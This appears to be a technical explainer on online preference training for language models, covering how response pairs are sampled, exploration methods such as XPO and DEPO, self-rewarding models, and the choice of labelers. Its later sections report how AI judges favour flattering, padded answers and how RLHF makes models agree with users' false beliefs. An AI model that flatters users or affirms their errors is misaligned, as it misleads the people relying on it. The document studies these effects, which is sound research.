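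Kim and colleagues can remove the dependence on coverage by changing the sampler. They draw half the data from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution over prompts and responses. They calculate this distribution before training using G-optimal designs, a tool from experimental statistics that minimizes the largest prediction variance. The fixed half makes the first-round estimate accurate enough that the updated policy covers the target well. Training on samples from this policy in the second round then gives an accurate final estimate. Two rounds of about dR²/ε² pairs each are enough, up to logarithmic factors, however badly the initial policy covers the target.

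This result shows that well-chosen outside responses can replace many rounds of on-policy sampling. But the calculation requires known features and a separate design over all possible responses to each prompt. That isn't directly feasible for a language model, and the experiments don't test this sampler.

### Guarantees for greedy sampling

A greedy method acts on its current reward estimates, with no bonus for uncertain responses. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove that such a method can learn efficiently. Its regret, the policy's total shortfall on the penalised objective over T rounds, grows only as log T, so the average shortfall per round goes to zero almost as fast as 1/T. They prove this for both Bradley-Terry and general preferences. For general preferences, the target is a policy that no other policy can beat on an objective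 that penalises both.

Their algorithm takes one response in each pair from the current policy and the other from the reference policy, which helps considerably. In the padded-and-careful example at β = 0.1, only about one in 730 million pairs drawn entirely from the misled policy contains both a careful response and another kind. When one response comes from the reference policy, which gives careful responses 10% of the time, about one pair in ten contains both.

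The proof relies on the KL penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no response can be more than e^(1/β) times as probable under the best policy as under the reference policy, so the reference policy gives some probability to every response the best policy can give. But the same factor multiplies the regret bound, and it grows from about 2.7 at β = 1 to 22,000 at β = 0.1 and 10⁴³ at β = 0.01. Wu and colleagues ran their simulations with six responses at β = 1, and greedy sampling had only slightly higher regret than methods with exploration bonuses. The reference policy has good coverage at β = 1, so the simulations provide little evidence about the small values of β common in language-model training.

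*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) goes further and proves that total regret can stay below a fixed limit regardless of the number of rounds. Under the paper's conditions, acting on any candidate preference model either loses nothing or loses at least some minimum amount. Once the data rule out the candidates that lose something, regret stops growing. Here too, the ratio of the policy's probabilities to the reference policy's can be as high as e^(2B/β), where B is the largest reward in absolute value. For B = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 485 million.

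Online DPO can fail for a long time without violating these guarantees. In Xie and colleagues' example at β = 0.01, it can lose at least 1/8 in each of the first 134,000 rounds, for a total regret of about 17,000, which is tiny next to the guarantees' constant of 10⁴³. The greedy guarantees apply as T grows with β fixed, whereas the counterexample shows how long online DPO can take to improve as β gets smaller.

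Whether plain sampling is enough also depends on the objective. Suppose the reference policy gives a certain response once in a billion times, and its reward is 1 higher than the alternatives'. At β = 0.1, the best policy for the penalised objective gives this response only about 0.002% of the time, so never finding it makes almost no difference to the objective. At β = 0.01, the best policy gives it practically always. If the developers want the highest reward and don't mind departures from the reference policy, failing to find the response loses a full point of reward at any β. Plain sampling can therefore be enough for a modest improvement on the reference policy in cases where it is not enough to find rare, much better answers.

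### When the reward range is large

A wide range of rewards, like a small β, can make the amount of preference data needed grow exponentially. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* traces this to the shape of the Bradley-Terry curve, which is nearly flat when one response is much better than the other. Suppose the reference policy's response has a reward of 0, the current policy's has 8 and the best possible response has 10. Against the reference response, the current one loses about once in 3,000 comparisons and the best one about once in 22,000, so labelers would need many thousands of comparisons to distinguish them. If labelers compare the two directly, the better one wins 88% of the time.

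The paper therefore predicts that drawing the second response from the reference policy will work poorly, although Wu and colleagues' guarantee uses that arrangement. Both can be right because Wu and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1, which limits the gap to 1. At a gap of 1, the slope of the curve is still 79% of its maximum, so labels remain informative even if the reference response usually loses. At a gap of 8, the slope is about 0.1% of its maximum.

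The proposed remedy combines an exploration bonus with a second sampler, which developers periodically replace with the latest trained policy. As that sampler improves, the current policy's responses are compared with ones closer to them in quality. The number of samples this algorithm needs grows polynomially with the reward range, whereas earlier bounds grew exponentially. The algorithm aims to maximize reward without a KL penalty, which is a harder goal than the one the greedy guarantees cover. Xie and colleagues' own exploration algorithm, XPO, avoids the exponential dependence on 1/β, but its bound still contains a factor of e^(2R_max), where R_max is the largest possible reward.

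### Conditions a practitioner can check

Developers can first compare β with the scale of the rewards. Dividing the typical gap in reward-model scores between good and ordinary responses to the same prompt by β, then exponentiating, gives the factor by which the odds between them change. For a gap of 2 at β = 0.5, the factor is 55, and an error of similar size would still leave some variety in the samples, which would allow the error to be corrected. At β = 0.1, the factor is about 485 million, and a single wrong estimate could remove a kind of response from the samples.

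Practitioners can also count how often the policy produces the kinds of response they care about. If 300 independent samples contain none, the true share is probably below 1% (the 95% upper limit). Counting them in the reference policy's samples is useful too, because if these responses are common there, drawing one response in each pair from the reference policy can bring them back. If they are missing from both sets of samples, practitioners need another source.

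The number of informative comparisons matters more than the number of labels. For a simple estimate of the reward gap between two kinds of response, the standard error is roughly

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{m\,p(1-p)}},$$

where m is the number of comparisons between those two kinds and p is the probability that the better one wins. In the misled batch of 1,000 pairs, about 10 compared careful responses with another kind. With p = 0.88, the standard error is about 1, which is half the true gap of 2. Cutting it to ¼ would take about 150 such comparisons. If p is very close to 1, even a large m provides little information, and a stronger opponent would help more than extra labels.

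A direct test is to split one round's labeling budget evenly between pairs from the current policy and pairs from the initial policy, train a copy of the model on each half, and have independent labelers compare the two models' outputs. If the current policy's pairs don't produce a better model, coverage may not be what limits progress, or the batch may be too small. Repeating the test with a batch several times larger would help distinguish these two explanations.

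## Choosing the prompts and responses to compare

If a batch contains too few informative comparisons, developers can change the prompts or the way they choose the two responses.

### Where the prompts come from

The simplest source of prompts is a fixed set that developers put together before training. Dong and colleagues took 60,000 prompts from six public datasets and used a different 20,000 in each of three rounds. Earlier rounds can't affect which prompts are in the set, but it covers only the uses that the people who compiled it thought of, so responses to prompts for uses discovered after release never get labeled.

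Prompts from users of the current model reflect real demand, but that demand depends partly on the model. People come back with the kinds of request it handled well and take the others elsewhere. Suppose half the users of an assistant ask about cooking, which it does well, and half ask about tax, which it does badly. If 90% of the cooking users and 60% of the tax users return each round, and nobody new arrives, tax questions make up only 1.7% of the prompts after ten rounds. A batch of 1,000 labels then includes about 17 on tax, the subject where the model most needs them.

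A language model can write any number of prompts, but many of them will be similar. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for 10,000 random personas, each with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. They reported only about 255 different names, 74 cities and 38 occupations. Prompts built around these personas would be far less varied than a developer might expect from a set of 10,000.

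If the policy writes its own prompts, any narrowing in one round can carry over into the next round's prompts. Using a separate model avoids this. Lanchantin and colleagues, for example, used a 405-billion-parameter Llama model to generate 6,000 story titles for an experiment on an 8-billion-parameter model. Those titles may be narrow, but training the smaller model can't make them narrower.

Developers can limit these effects by reserving part of every batch for a fixed set of prompts. If a fraction f of the batch comes from the fixed set, and a subject makes up a fraction q of that set, the subject gets at least f × q of the labels whatever users do. In the tax example, reserving 30% of the batch for an evenly split fixed set gives tax about 162 labels per 1,000 after ten rounds instead of 17. However, 300 labels a round then don't follow current demand, and the reserve doesn't help subjects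 missing from the fixed set.

There is little direct evidence on mixing prompt sources. Xie and colleagues, for instance, used the same prompts for both of the methods they trained, so their results can't show how much a reserve helps or how large it should be. The case for a reserve rests mainly on arithmetic like this. Nie and colleagues' prompt quotas are a similar safeguard in a deployed system.

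### Fixed prompts with narrowing responses

Responses can narrow even when the prompt is fixed. Lanchantin and colleagues trained the smaller Llama model on a single prompt, the persona request. An answer got a reward of 1 if it was in a valid data format with all three fields, and 0 otherwise. After training, they sampled 10,000 answers and divided the number of distinct names, cities or occupations by the number of valid answers.

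Averaged over the three fields, distinct values made up 20.4% of valid answers after offline DPO and 8.5% after online DPO. Nearly all the answers were valid in both cases, so these percentages correspond to roughly 2,000 and 850 distinct values. The starting model's 24.1% is harder to compare because fewer than half of its answers were valid, and a smaller sample tends to contain fewer repeats.

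Every valid persona earned the same reward, so a wrong score can't explain the loss of variety. In their simplified equations, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar derived that DPO's loss tends to favour the rarer of two correct answers, but the loss of variety here is evidence against relying on that tendency. Training on one prompt is an extreme case, and a broad prompt set might slow the narrowing. But the prompts only determine what the policy responds to, so developers need other methods to influence which responses labelers see.

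### One response from the reference policy

The easiest way to bring back a missing kind of response is to pair the current policy's response with one from the reference policy, as Wu and colleagues do. In the padded-and-careful example at β = 0.1, 1,000 such pairs contain about 600 padded–plain comparisons, 300 padded–padded and 100 padded–careful. When both responses come from the misled policy, they are almost never of different kinds.

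This corrects both of the reward model's errors in one round. The reward model predicts that padded will win 439 of its 600 comparisons with plain, but padded wins only about 300. The model also predicts that careful will win about 12 of its 100 comparisons with padded, but careful wins about 88. With 100 comparisons, the estimated gap between careful and padded has a standard error of about 0.3. The true gap is 2, so the estimate is easily precise enough to reverse the ranking. With the scores close to their true values, the next policy gives careful responses almost every time.

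The method needs no extra labels, and it uses the reference model that DPO training already requires. But it can't restore a response that the reference policy hardly ever gives.

Xiong and colleagues give a more formal condition. In their setup, the current policy, called the main agent, produces one response, and an enhancer produces the second. Their theory supports using the reference policy as the enhancer when developers also have a diverse offline dataset. The dataset must cover the differences between the best policy's responses and the reference policy's, and be about as large as the set of comparisons developers will collect online. They think this is realistic because Meta started Llama 2's preference training with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and collected 1.4 million more.

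If no such dataset exists, they propose an enhancer that differs from the current policy in the ways that past comparisons have covered least, with a limit on how far it can move. This enhancer has no exact formula when the model is a neural network, so developers use substitutes. Anthropic paired snapshots from different stages of training. Meta also varied the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is.

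Reference partners become less useful as the policy improves. In the next round of the example, the current policy's response is always careful, and in 900 of 1,000 pairs the other response is plain or padded. Labelers choose the careful response in 88% of those 900 pairs, as the corrected reward model already predicts. Only the other 100 pairs compare two careful responses, which could show what makes one better than the other. If both responses came from the current policy, nearly all 1,000 pairs would compare two careful responses.

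Zhang, Tang and colleagues found some evidence of this problem in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for three rounds, using a reward model to label the response pairs. When both responses in a pair came from the current policy, the final win rate was 92.5% and the average reward was 0.21. When one came from the previous round's policy and the other from the reference policy, the win rate was 91.7% and the average reward was −2.63.

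Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to overly easy comparisons, but they changed both responses in the pair. The reward of −2.63 is close to the −2.84 that current-policy pairs had reached a round earlier, so using an older policy may account for much of the difference.

It makes sense to pair many of the policy's responses with responses from the reference policy while the policy is missing kinds of response that the reference policy still gives, and to pair fewer once those kinds are common again in the policy's responses.

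### XPO and optimism

XPO is the exploration algorithm that Xie and colleagues propose for responses that the reference policy rarely gives. It changes the training objective so that the policy shifts probability towards responses that labelers haven't compared yet. For each prompt $x_i$, the algorithm draws one response from the current policy and one, $\tilde y_i$, from the reference policy. After labeling, the next policy minimises

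$$\alpha \sum_i \log \pi(\tilde y_i \mid x_i) \;-\; \sum_i \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{w,i} \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{w,i} \mid x_i)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{l,i} \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{l,i} \mid x_i)}\right).$$

The first part is the exploration bonus, weighted by α. It gets smaller when the policy gives less probability to the responses that came from the reference policy. Since probabilities add up to one, the probability taken from those responses has to go to others. The second part is the ordinary DPO loss over all comparisons so far.

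In the sky example, suppose a small first batch contains only A, the plain explanation, and B, the jargon-filled one. As with the absurd response D, raising C, the demonstration with milk, from 1% to 20% leaves the DPO loss unchanged if the ratio of A to B stays the same. But it lowers each $\log \pi(\tilde y_i)$ by about 0.21, so the policy with more C has a lower total. About a fifth of the next round's pairs then compare C with A or B, which lets labelers judge it. If they dislike C, minimizing the DPO loss on the new comparisons lowers its probability again.

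Reinforcement learning researchers call this approach optimism, because the learner acts on the most favourable view that fits the data. The DPO rearrangement given earlier shows how the bonus achieves this:

$$\beta \log Z(x) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The left-hand side is also the highest value that any policy can reach on the penalised objective for the prompt. If a reference response keeps the same reward but becomes less probable, the implied value of the best policy rises. XPO therefore favours policies that fit the labels and imply that much better responses exist.

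The bonus doesn't distinguish good untried responses from bad ones. Moving 19 percentage points of probability to a garbled answer would lower the first part of the objective by the same amount as moving them to C. Labelers could then spend much of their time rejecting implausible text, especially if α is large.

Xie and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of comparisons this search needs, which grows in proportion to a quantity they call coverability. Coverability is the largest factor by which any candidate policy's probability for a response exceeds that of a single sampling distribution, chosen to make this factor as small as possible. In their two-response example, where online DPO can fail for an exponentially long time, coverability is at most 2, because no policy can give a response more than twice as often as a distribution that gives each response half the time. This holds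 however rarely the reference policy gives the better response.

For a language model, coverability could be very large because the candidate policies can differ in many ways. The proof also assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the objective, and Xie and colleagues expect this minimum to be harder to find as β gets smaller.

The XPO experiments ran for three rounds, using the same starting model and prompts as Dong and colleagues and labels from a preference model. XPO finished at 29.4% on the length-corrected version of AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 27.3% for the same training without its exploration bonus. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, it scored 27.2 with the bonus and 24.9 without.

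Xie and colleagues warn that a different random seed can change these win rates by 3 or 4 points, so their experiment alone is weak evidence. Zhang and colleagues later used a different labeler and found a similar gap on AlpacaEval, 38.2% against 36.1%, with reported uncertainties of 0.7 and 0.6 points. A small real benefit therefore seems likely. These results mainly concern the bonus, because Xie and colleagues say they drew their batches of pairs from the current policy.

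### DEPO and poorly covered differences

XPO's bonus doesn't measure which differences between responses past comparisons have already covered. DEPO, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in May 2026, does. It represents a response by the language model's internal activations, averaged over the response and compressed to 512 numbers. Each comparison becomes a vector ψ, the difference between the two responses' representations. The uncertainty about a pair after t comparisons is proportional to

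$$\sqrt{\psi^\top V_t^{-1} \psi}, \qquad V_t = \lambda I + \sum_{s=1}^{t} \psi_s \psi_s^\top,$$

where λ is a constant that keeps the calculation stable.

Suppose there are only two features, length and checking, and λ = 1. Labelers have compared 100 pairs whose responses differ only in length, by one unit. The formula gives an uncertainty of about 0.1 for another such pair and 1 for a pair that differs only in checking. After labelers compare three pairs that differ only in checking, the uncertainty for that kind of pair drops to 0.5.

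DEPO adds this uncertainty to the estimated reward gap in its exploration bonus to keep a few bad labels from eliminating kinds of response that labelers have rarely compared. This adds little computation. The practical version calculates the bonus only on stored comparisons to save sampling, so it may preserve a kind of response that has appeared once or twice but has no direct way to find one that has never appeared.

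Zhang and colleagues ran DEPO for three rounds and compared it with three other algorithms run for the same number of rounds: online DPO, XPO, and POPO, which comes from *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*. In a separate experiment on LiveCodeBench, the preferred program was the one that passed more test cases.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Win rate on prompts like those in training | Code, easy | Code, medium | Code, hard |
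|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 36.1 | 72.5 | 57.6 | 14.5 | 8.7 |
| XPO | 38.2 | 72.9 | 58.4 | 15.2 | 9.4 |
| POPO | 40.1 | 73.2 | 58.2 | 15.0 | 9.2 |
| DEPO | 41.6 | 74.1 | 62.5 | 18.8 | 9.7 |

The programming results are the most persuasive because neither the labels nor the scores come from a reward model. DEPO beats the next-best method by about 4 points on easy and medium problems, though these results have no error bars. The win rates in the third column are weaker evidence because the same model supplied the training labels and judged the outcome.

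It is unclear how much of the gain comes from measuring uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues scale the uncertainty so that a typical stored comparison gets about 0.02, which changes its weight in the exploration term by at most about 2%. They tried settings from 0.01 to 0.1 but not 0, which would have isolated the effect. As printed, their practical formula raises the probability of the second sampler's responses, whereas the theoretical bonus lowers it, so one of the two may contain a sign error.

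Results may also vary from run to run by more than they differ between methods. Cutting the bonus's overall weight to a tenth should make DEPO behave more like online DPO, which had an average reward of −2.36 on the training-type prompts. But DEPO scored −3.89 at the lower weight and −1.94 at the default. Doubling the default weight lowered the win rate on these prompts from 74.1% to 72.4%.

Zhang and colleagues report that DEPO's comparisons covered more kinds of difference, but the figures don't fit their definitions. They report that, for online DPO, ten directions account for 69% of the variation and the effective dimension, a measure of how evenly the variation is spread, is 73% of the maximum. But if ten directions account for 69%, the effective dimension can be at most 10/0.69², or 21, which is 4% of the maximum of 512.

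Zhang and colleagues' theoretical analysis also doesn't show an improvement. Their general regret bound contains a term proportional to d√T for d features and T rounds. When comparisons vary in every direction, they replace it with √(dT/γ), where γ is the average squared difference in the least-covered direction. But they assume that ψ has length at most 1, so γ can't exceed 1/d. The new term equals the old one when γ is 1/d and is larger for any smaller γ. The evidence for DEPO is therefore its benchmark results, mostly the programming ones.

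### Best against worst

Developers can also generate more than two responses to a prompt and choose which two to compare. Dong and colleagues sample half of the responses for each prompt at temperature 1.0 and half at 0.7, then pair the best-scored response with the worst, dropping the pair if the two are identical. They report 8 responses per prompt when they explain this rule but 16 when they describe the data. At 16 per prompt, a round of 20,000 comparisons requires 320,000 responses.

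The next table shows the expected number of comparisons per 1,000 pairs for three ways of choosing pairs, applied to the misled policies in the padded-and-careful example.

| How developers choose the pair | Responses generated per pair | Padded–plain, β = 0.5 | Careful–other, β = 0.5 | Padded–plain, β = 0.1 | Careful–other, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the current policy | 2 | 332 | 10 | 0.2 | practically 0 |
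| One from the current policy, one from the reference policy | 2 | 534 | 104 | 600 | 100 |
| Highest- and lowest-scored of eight from the current policy | 8 | 821 | 38 | 0.7 | practically 0 |

At β = 0.5, best-against-worst selection nearly quadruples the number of comparisons that include careful, because the reward model wrongly ranks careful last and so any careful response among the eight samples enters the pair as the worst response. At β = 0.1, selection makes little practical difference. Eight samples are only four times as likely as two to include a very rare response, and careful enters about one pair in 180 million.

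Even at β = 0.5, the 38 comparisons can expose the reward model's error only if the labeler doesn't share it. People would choose careful in about 33 of them, which would quickly raise its score. But Dong and colleagues use the reward model's ranking as the label, so in this example all 38 comparisons would record careful as the loser and lower its probability further.

Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses also exaggerates differences in anything that correlates with the score. If scores are roughly normally distributed, the average gap between the highest and lowest scores among eight responses is about 2.5 times the average gap between two. In Dong and colleagues' reward model, the correlation between score and length is only 0.06. The preferred response in a best-against-worst pair is then about 0.17 standard deviations longer than the rejected one, compared with 0.07 for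 a random pair. The difference is small, but it pushes the policy in the same direction across prompts.

Dong and colleagues found that their trained model's answers were much longer. When they subtracted a penalty for length from the score before choosing pairs, the average answer length on Arena-Hard prompts fell from 656 to 382. The length-corrected AlpacaEval score rose from 31.3% to 38.1%, but the Arena-Hard score fell from 29.1 to 22.1. They suspect that Arena-Hard favours long answers.

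The full method works well on chat benchmarks. On AlpacaEval, the starting model scored 10.2%, offline DPO scored 22.5% and the three-round version scored 31.3%. These figures don't isolate the effect of choosing the best and worst responses.

Xie and colleagues used the same starting model and prompts but only two responses per prompt, which allows a rough comparison. In their tests, Dong and colleagues' final model scored 31.7% on AlpacaEval, against 27.3% for online DPO with two responses. It also did better on grade-school mathematics (78.6% to 72.9%) but worse on Arena-Hard (23.1 to 24.9). The labeling models differed too, so we can't tell from these results whether the extra responses are worth generating. Best-against-worst pairs also become less informative as the reward model improves, because it can already predict most of their labels.

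### Rare responses among the good ones

Best-against-worst selection doesn't account for how common a response is. DivPO, a method from Lanchantin and colleagues, uses rarity to choose both responses in the pair. The preferred response is the rarest of those scoring near the top, and the rejected response is the most common of those scoring near the bottom. If the threshold ρ is 30%, "near" means within 30% of the score range from either end. At ρ = 0, the method is the same as best-against-worst selection. Developers can measure rarity by a response's probability under the policy, by how common its words are, or by asking another language model to judge.

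On the persona task, the online version produced roughly 5,400 distinct values (54.1%), more than six times the 850 from online DPO. Lanchantin and colleagues describe this as a 45.6% improvement, which is the difference in percentage points.

In another task, the models listed five words for a story with a given title. Lanchantin and colleagues generated 100 responses per training prompt, far more than the methods above need. With ρ = 30%, DivPO's lists had 74.6% more variety than DPO's and scored 6.4% lower on a reward model.

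The original Llama model then turned the lists into short stories. Stories from DPO's lists had 708 distinct words by the paper's measure and a quality score of 0.164. With DivPO's lists, the stories had 814 distinct words and scored 0.160 at ρ = 30%, while at ρ = 50% they had 921 and scored 0.153. Stories from the original model's own lists had 766 distinct words and scored 0.161, so the highest DivPO setting increased variety but lowered quality.

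These are all creative tasks, in which many answers can be equally good. On a factual question, rare answers are often wrong, and DivPO depends on the reward model to keep them out of the preferred group. Reward models can miss obvious defects. Lanchantin and colleagues found that theirs did not penalise lists with the wrong number of words, so they set those scores to 0 during evaluation. If a defective response gets a high score during training, its rarity makes DivPO more likely to select it.

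DivPO also doesn't help responses that the reward model underrates. In the padded-and-careful example, careful responses score lowest, so at ρ = 30% they can enter a pair only as the rejected response. DivPO protects variety among responses that already score well, but developers would still need reference partners or another outside source to correct the score of careful responses.

The pairs also differ in meaning from ordinary preference labels. On the persona task, most preferred answers were rarer than the rejected ones but no better. A reward model trained on such pairs would learn to score unusual answers higher, so developers who retrain a reward model each round should keep these pairs out of its training data.

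## Choosing who gives the labels

Bringing careful responses back into the comparisons helps only if the labeler recognises that they are better. Developers usually choose among people, an independent AI judge, a reward model they train once and then freeze, and the policy itself. These labelers differ in how much new information each round of labels adds to the loop.

The table shows how each labeler would label 1,000 pairs from the misled policy in the padded-and-careful example at β = 0.5. About 332 of these pairs compare a padded response with a plain one, and 10 compare a careful response with another kind. The AI judge in the table agrees with people except that it picks padded over plain 60% of the time. The frozen reward model picks the response it scores higher, and the policy picks the one it is more likely to give.

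| Labeler | Padded wins, of 332 | Careful wins, of 10 | What a new round adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 166 | 9 | Fresh judgments of the new responses |
| Independent AI judge | 199 | 9 | Another model's judgments, including its biases |
| Frozen reward model | 332 | 0 | Old judgments applied to new responses |
| Policy judging itself | 332 | 0 | The policy's current ranking of its own responses |

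### Why a frozen reward model can't find its own errors

A frozen reward model can score any text, so it can rank responses that no person has compared. The policy can learn from these rankings for several rounds, and Kim and colleagues used labels of this kind when they measured gains from on-policy sampling. But the reward model always gives the same response the same score, however many labels it produces.

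The Bradley-Terry loss shows why retraining on those labels doesn't help. Suppose a reward model scores padded above plain by a gap g, and padded wins a fraction q of the comparisons. The slope of the average loss with respect to g is σ(g) − q. With g = 1, σ(g) is 0.73. People choose padded half the time, so with their labels the slope is 0.23 and training shrinks the gap. If the reward model supplies labels at its own predicted rate, q is also 0.73, so the slope is zero and training leaves the gap unchanged. If it always picks the higher score, q is 1 and training increases the error by widening the gap.

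Dong and colleagues' method has this limit, so any error in their reward model stays until someone compares its labels with another source.

### A policy that judges itself

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) tried to remove this limit by letting the judge improve along with the policy. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of grading answers. The model had written the grading examples itself, and they kept only those whose scores matched human rankings.

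In each later round, the model generated four answers to each prompt and graded each answer three times on a five-point scale. For each prompt, the researchers paired the answers with the highest and lowest average grades, then trained the model on these pairs with DPO. A separate, fixed model generated the prompts. The first round in the table is the supervised fine-tuning, so only two rounds used the model's own labels.

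| Round | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, AlpacaEval 2.0 | Agreement with human rankings | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.94% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| 2 | 15.38% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| 3 | 20.44% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

The policy's win rates on the benchmark rose, but they are not corrected for length, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers may account for some of the gain. In a blind test on 50 prompts, the researchers themselves also preferred the later models to the supervised baseline by growing margins.

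The evidence that the judge improved is weaker. Training on grading examples that had been filtered using human rankings raised agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%. Two rounds of self-labeling added 3 points in total, but with 541 evaluation examples, each round's gain is about as large as the sampling error. The wording of the grading prompt had a far larger effect, since the baseline model's agreement was only 26.6% with a different prompt.

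The test also used answers that people had written. A judge can rank those well and still miss the faults in its own answers, because the gaps in knowledge that cause a wrong answer can also make it look right. The benchmark results fit this explanation. Self-rewarding improved results on most kinds of AlpacaEval prompt but not on mathematics or logical reasoning, and the score on grade-school mathematics fell from 60.3 to 57.7 between rounds 1 and 3. Yuan and colleagues conclude that their method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has.

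A follow-up experiment casts more doubt on the labels. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, repeated the procedure with the smaller Mistral-7B. They compared the model's prompted grades with its implicit DPO reward, which is computed from its probabilities. On newly generated pairs, the two disagreed 49.5% of the time in the first round and 52.5% in the third.

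Two judges with accuracies a and b and independent errors agree with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). This probability is one half only if at least one judge is guessing. The disagreement was almost as high on pairs the model had just trained on, where the implied reward should match the previous round's labels. Zhou and colleagues infer that the new model, acting as judge, often contradicted its predecessor's labels.

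Their remedy trains the model's two judges to agree and uses only the preference pairs on which they do. The paper reports a 14% improvement in the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0. The method also penalises length when predicting preferences, which may explain part of the gain. Agreement between two judges in the same model can't expose an error they share. For example, if both rank a careful answer below a padded one, the filter keeps that label as reliable.

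In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that repeated self-rewarding can overcome a poor start, as the initial model's influence fades exponentially over the rounds. Their proof uses a simpler judge, which rewards each response with the log of its probability under the current policy, and a penalty for departing from the latest policy instead of the original one. With β = 1, each ideal update then squares every probability and rescales them to sum to one.

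Applied to the reference policy in the padded-and-careful example, that update gives:

| Updates | Plain | Padded | Careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 1 | 78.3% | 19.6% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 94.0% | 5.9% | 0.07% |
| 3 | 99.6% | 0.4% | practically 0 |

Fu and colleagues count an update as a failure if the policy gives its most likely response no more than half the time. By that standard the process in the table succeeds, even though people would prefer a careful response to a plain one 88% of the time. Greater confidence helps when a model's most common answer is usually right, though it can't help where that answer is wrong. Fu and colleagues cite work in which this kind of reward beat trained reward models on reasoning tasks.

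Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested labels that contain no judgment of quality in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave a small Qwen model a trait, such as superstitious optimism, then ran DPO repeatedly. Every label favoured the latest model's response over the original model's. The trait usually grew or held steady from cycle to cycle, and in some runs it reached an extreme. When each cycle restarted from the original model, the trait mostly did not grow.

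The 2026 survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* treats as an open question whether training a model's own verifier removes this circularity or only moves it elsewhere.

### What an independent AI judge adds

A judge from another developer is trained on different data and may have information the policy lacks. This helps only where the two models' errors differ. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured five preferences that AI judges might share: for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness.

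They had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate one of these features, which gave pairs of answers that differed mainly in that feature. For each feature, they collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs and took the majority. They then ran four reward models and three general-purpose models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) on the same kind of pairs.

Across the five features, the models' choice conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. This doesn't mean that 39.4% of human labels were biased. The pairs were designed to expose these tastes, so ordinary pairs would probably produce less conflict. Still, guessing would conflict with the majority about half the time, so the models did only modestly better.

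For the reward models, the conflict was above 50% for vagueness and jargon but only about 15% for list formatting, which people also liked. The general-purpose judges chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Using several such judges wouldn't remove a preference they share.

A similar overall rate can hide disagreement on individual pairs. The reward models chose flattering answers about as often as people did, but their choices conflicted with the majority's on 40.6% of the flattery pairs.

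Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked for the source of these preferences in the reward models' training data. When only one of two answers used a list, people preferred the one with the list 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. On the constructed pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices but −0.12 with people's. A mild pattern in human labels can therefore become much stronger in a model trained on them.

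### When people prefer agreement

Human labels add the most information about what people prefer, but developers may want something else, such as accuracy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows when optimisation makes a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief.

Take a prompt that contains such a belief, and let p be the probability that the reference policy agrees with it. Let m₁ be the average of exp(reward/β) over the reference policy's agreeing responses, and m₀ the same average over its correcting ones. (Their paper uses β for the inverse of the KL coefficient, so the formulas here look different from theirs.) The ideal policy update changes the probability of agreement by

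$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}.$$

Agreement rises exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. The change is close to zero if the reference policy almost always corrects the user, because p is then tiny.

Suppose the policy agrees 20% of the time and labelers prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one in 62% of comparisons. This corresponds to a reward gap of 0.5. At β = 0.5, m₁ is e times m₀, and the share of agreeing responses rises to 40%. The reward model predicts the labels correctly, so more labels from the same people would confirm the gap.

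That result is for a fixed reference policy. If developers update the reference each round, the same rewards compound, and after five rounds the policy agrees 97% of the time.

The condition reduces to a comparison of average rewards when β is large, but a few very high scores can decide the outcome when β is small. Suppose every correction scores 0, while 95% of agreeing responses score −0.2 and the other 5%, the most charming ones, score +2. Agreeing responses then average −0.09, which is lower than the average for corrections. At β = 2 their share falls from 20% to 19.9%, but at β = 0.5 it rises to 46%.

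Shapira and colleagues trace the gap in average reward between agreeing and correcting responses back to the labels. Only comparisons between the two kinds of response affect it. If the Bradley-Terry model fits, agreement gets the higher average reward exactly when the average log-odds of preferring it in those comparisons is positive. Agreement can therefore get the lower average reward even if labelers favour it in most pairs. If they favour it 55% to 45% in nine pairs out of ten but reject it 95% to 5% in the tenth, the average log-odds is −0.11.

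To see how often the condition holds in practice, they added a user's wrong belief to factual questions and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Public reward models scored the agreeing answers higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Choosing the highest-scored of several answers made agreement more common on those prompts as the number of answers grew, and less common on the rest.

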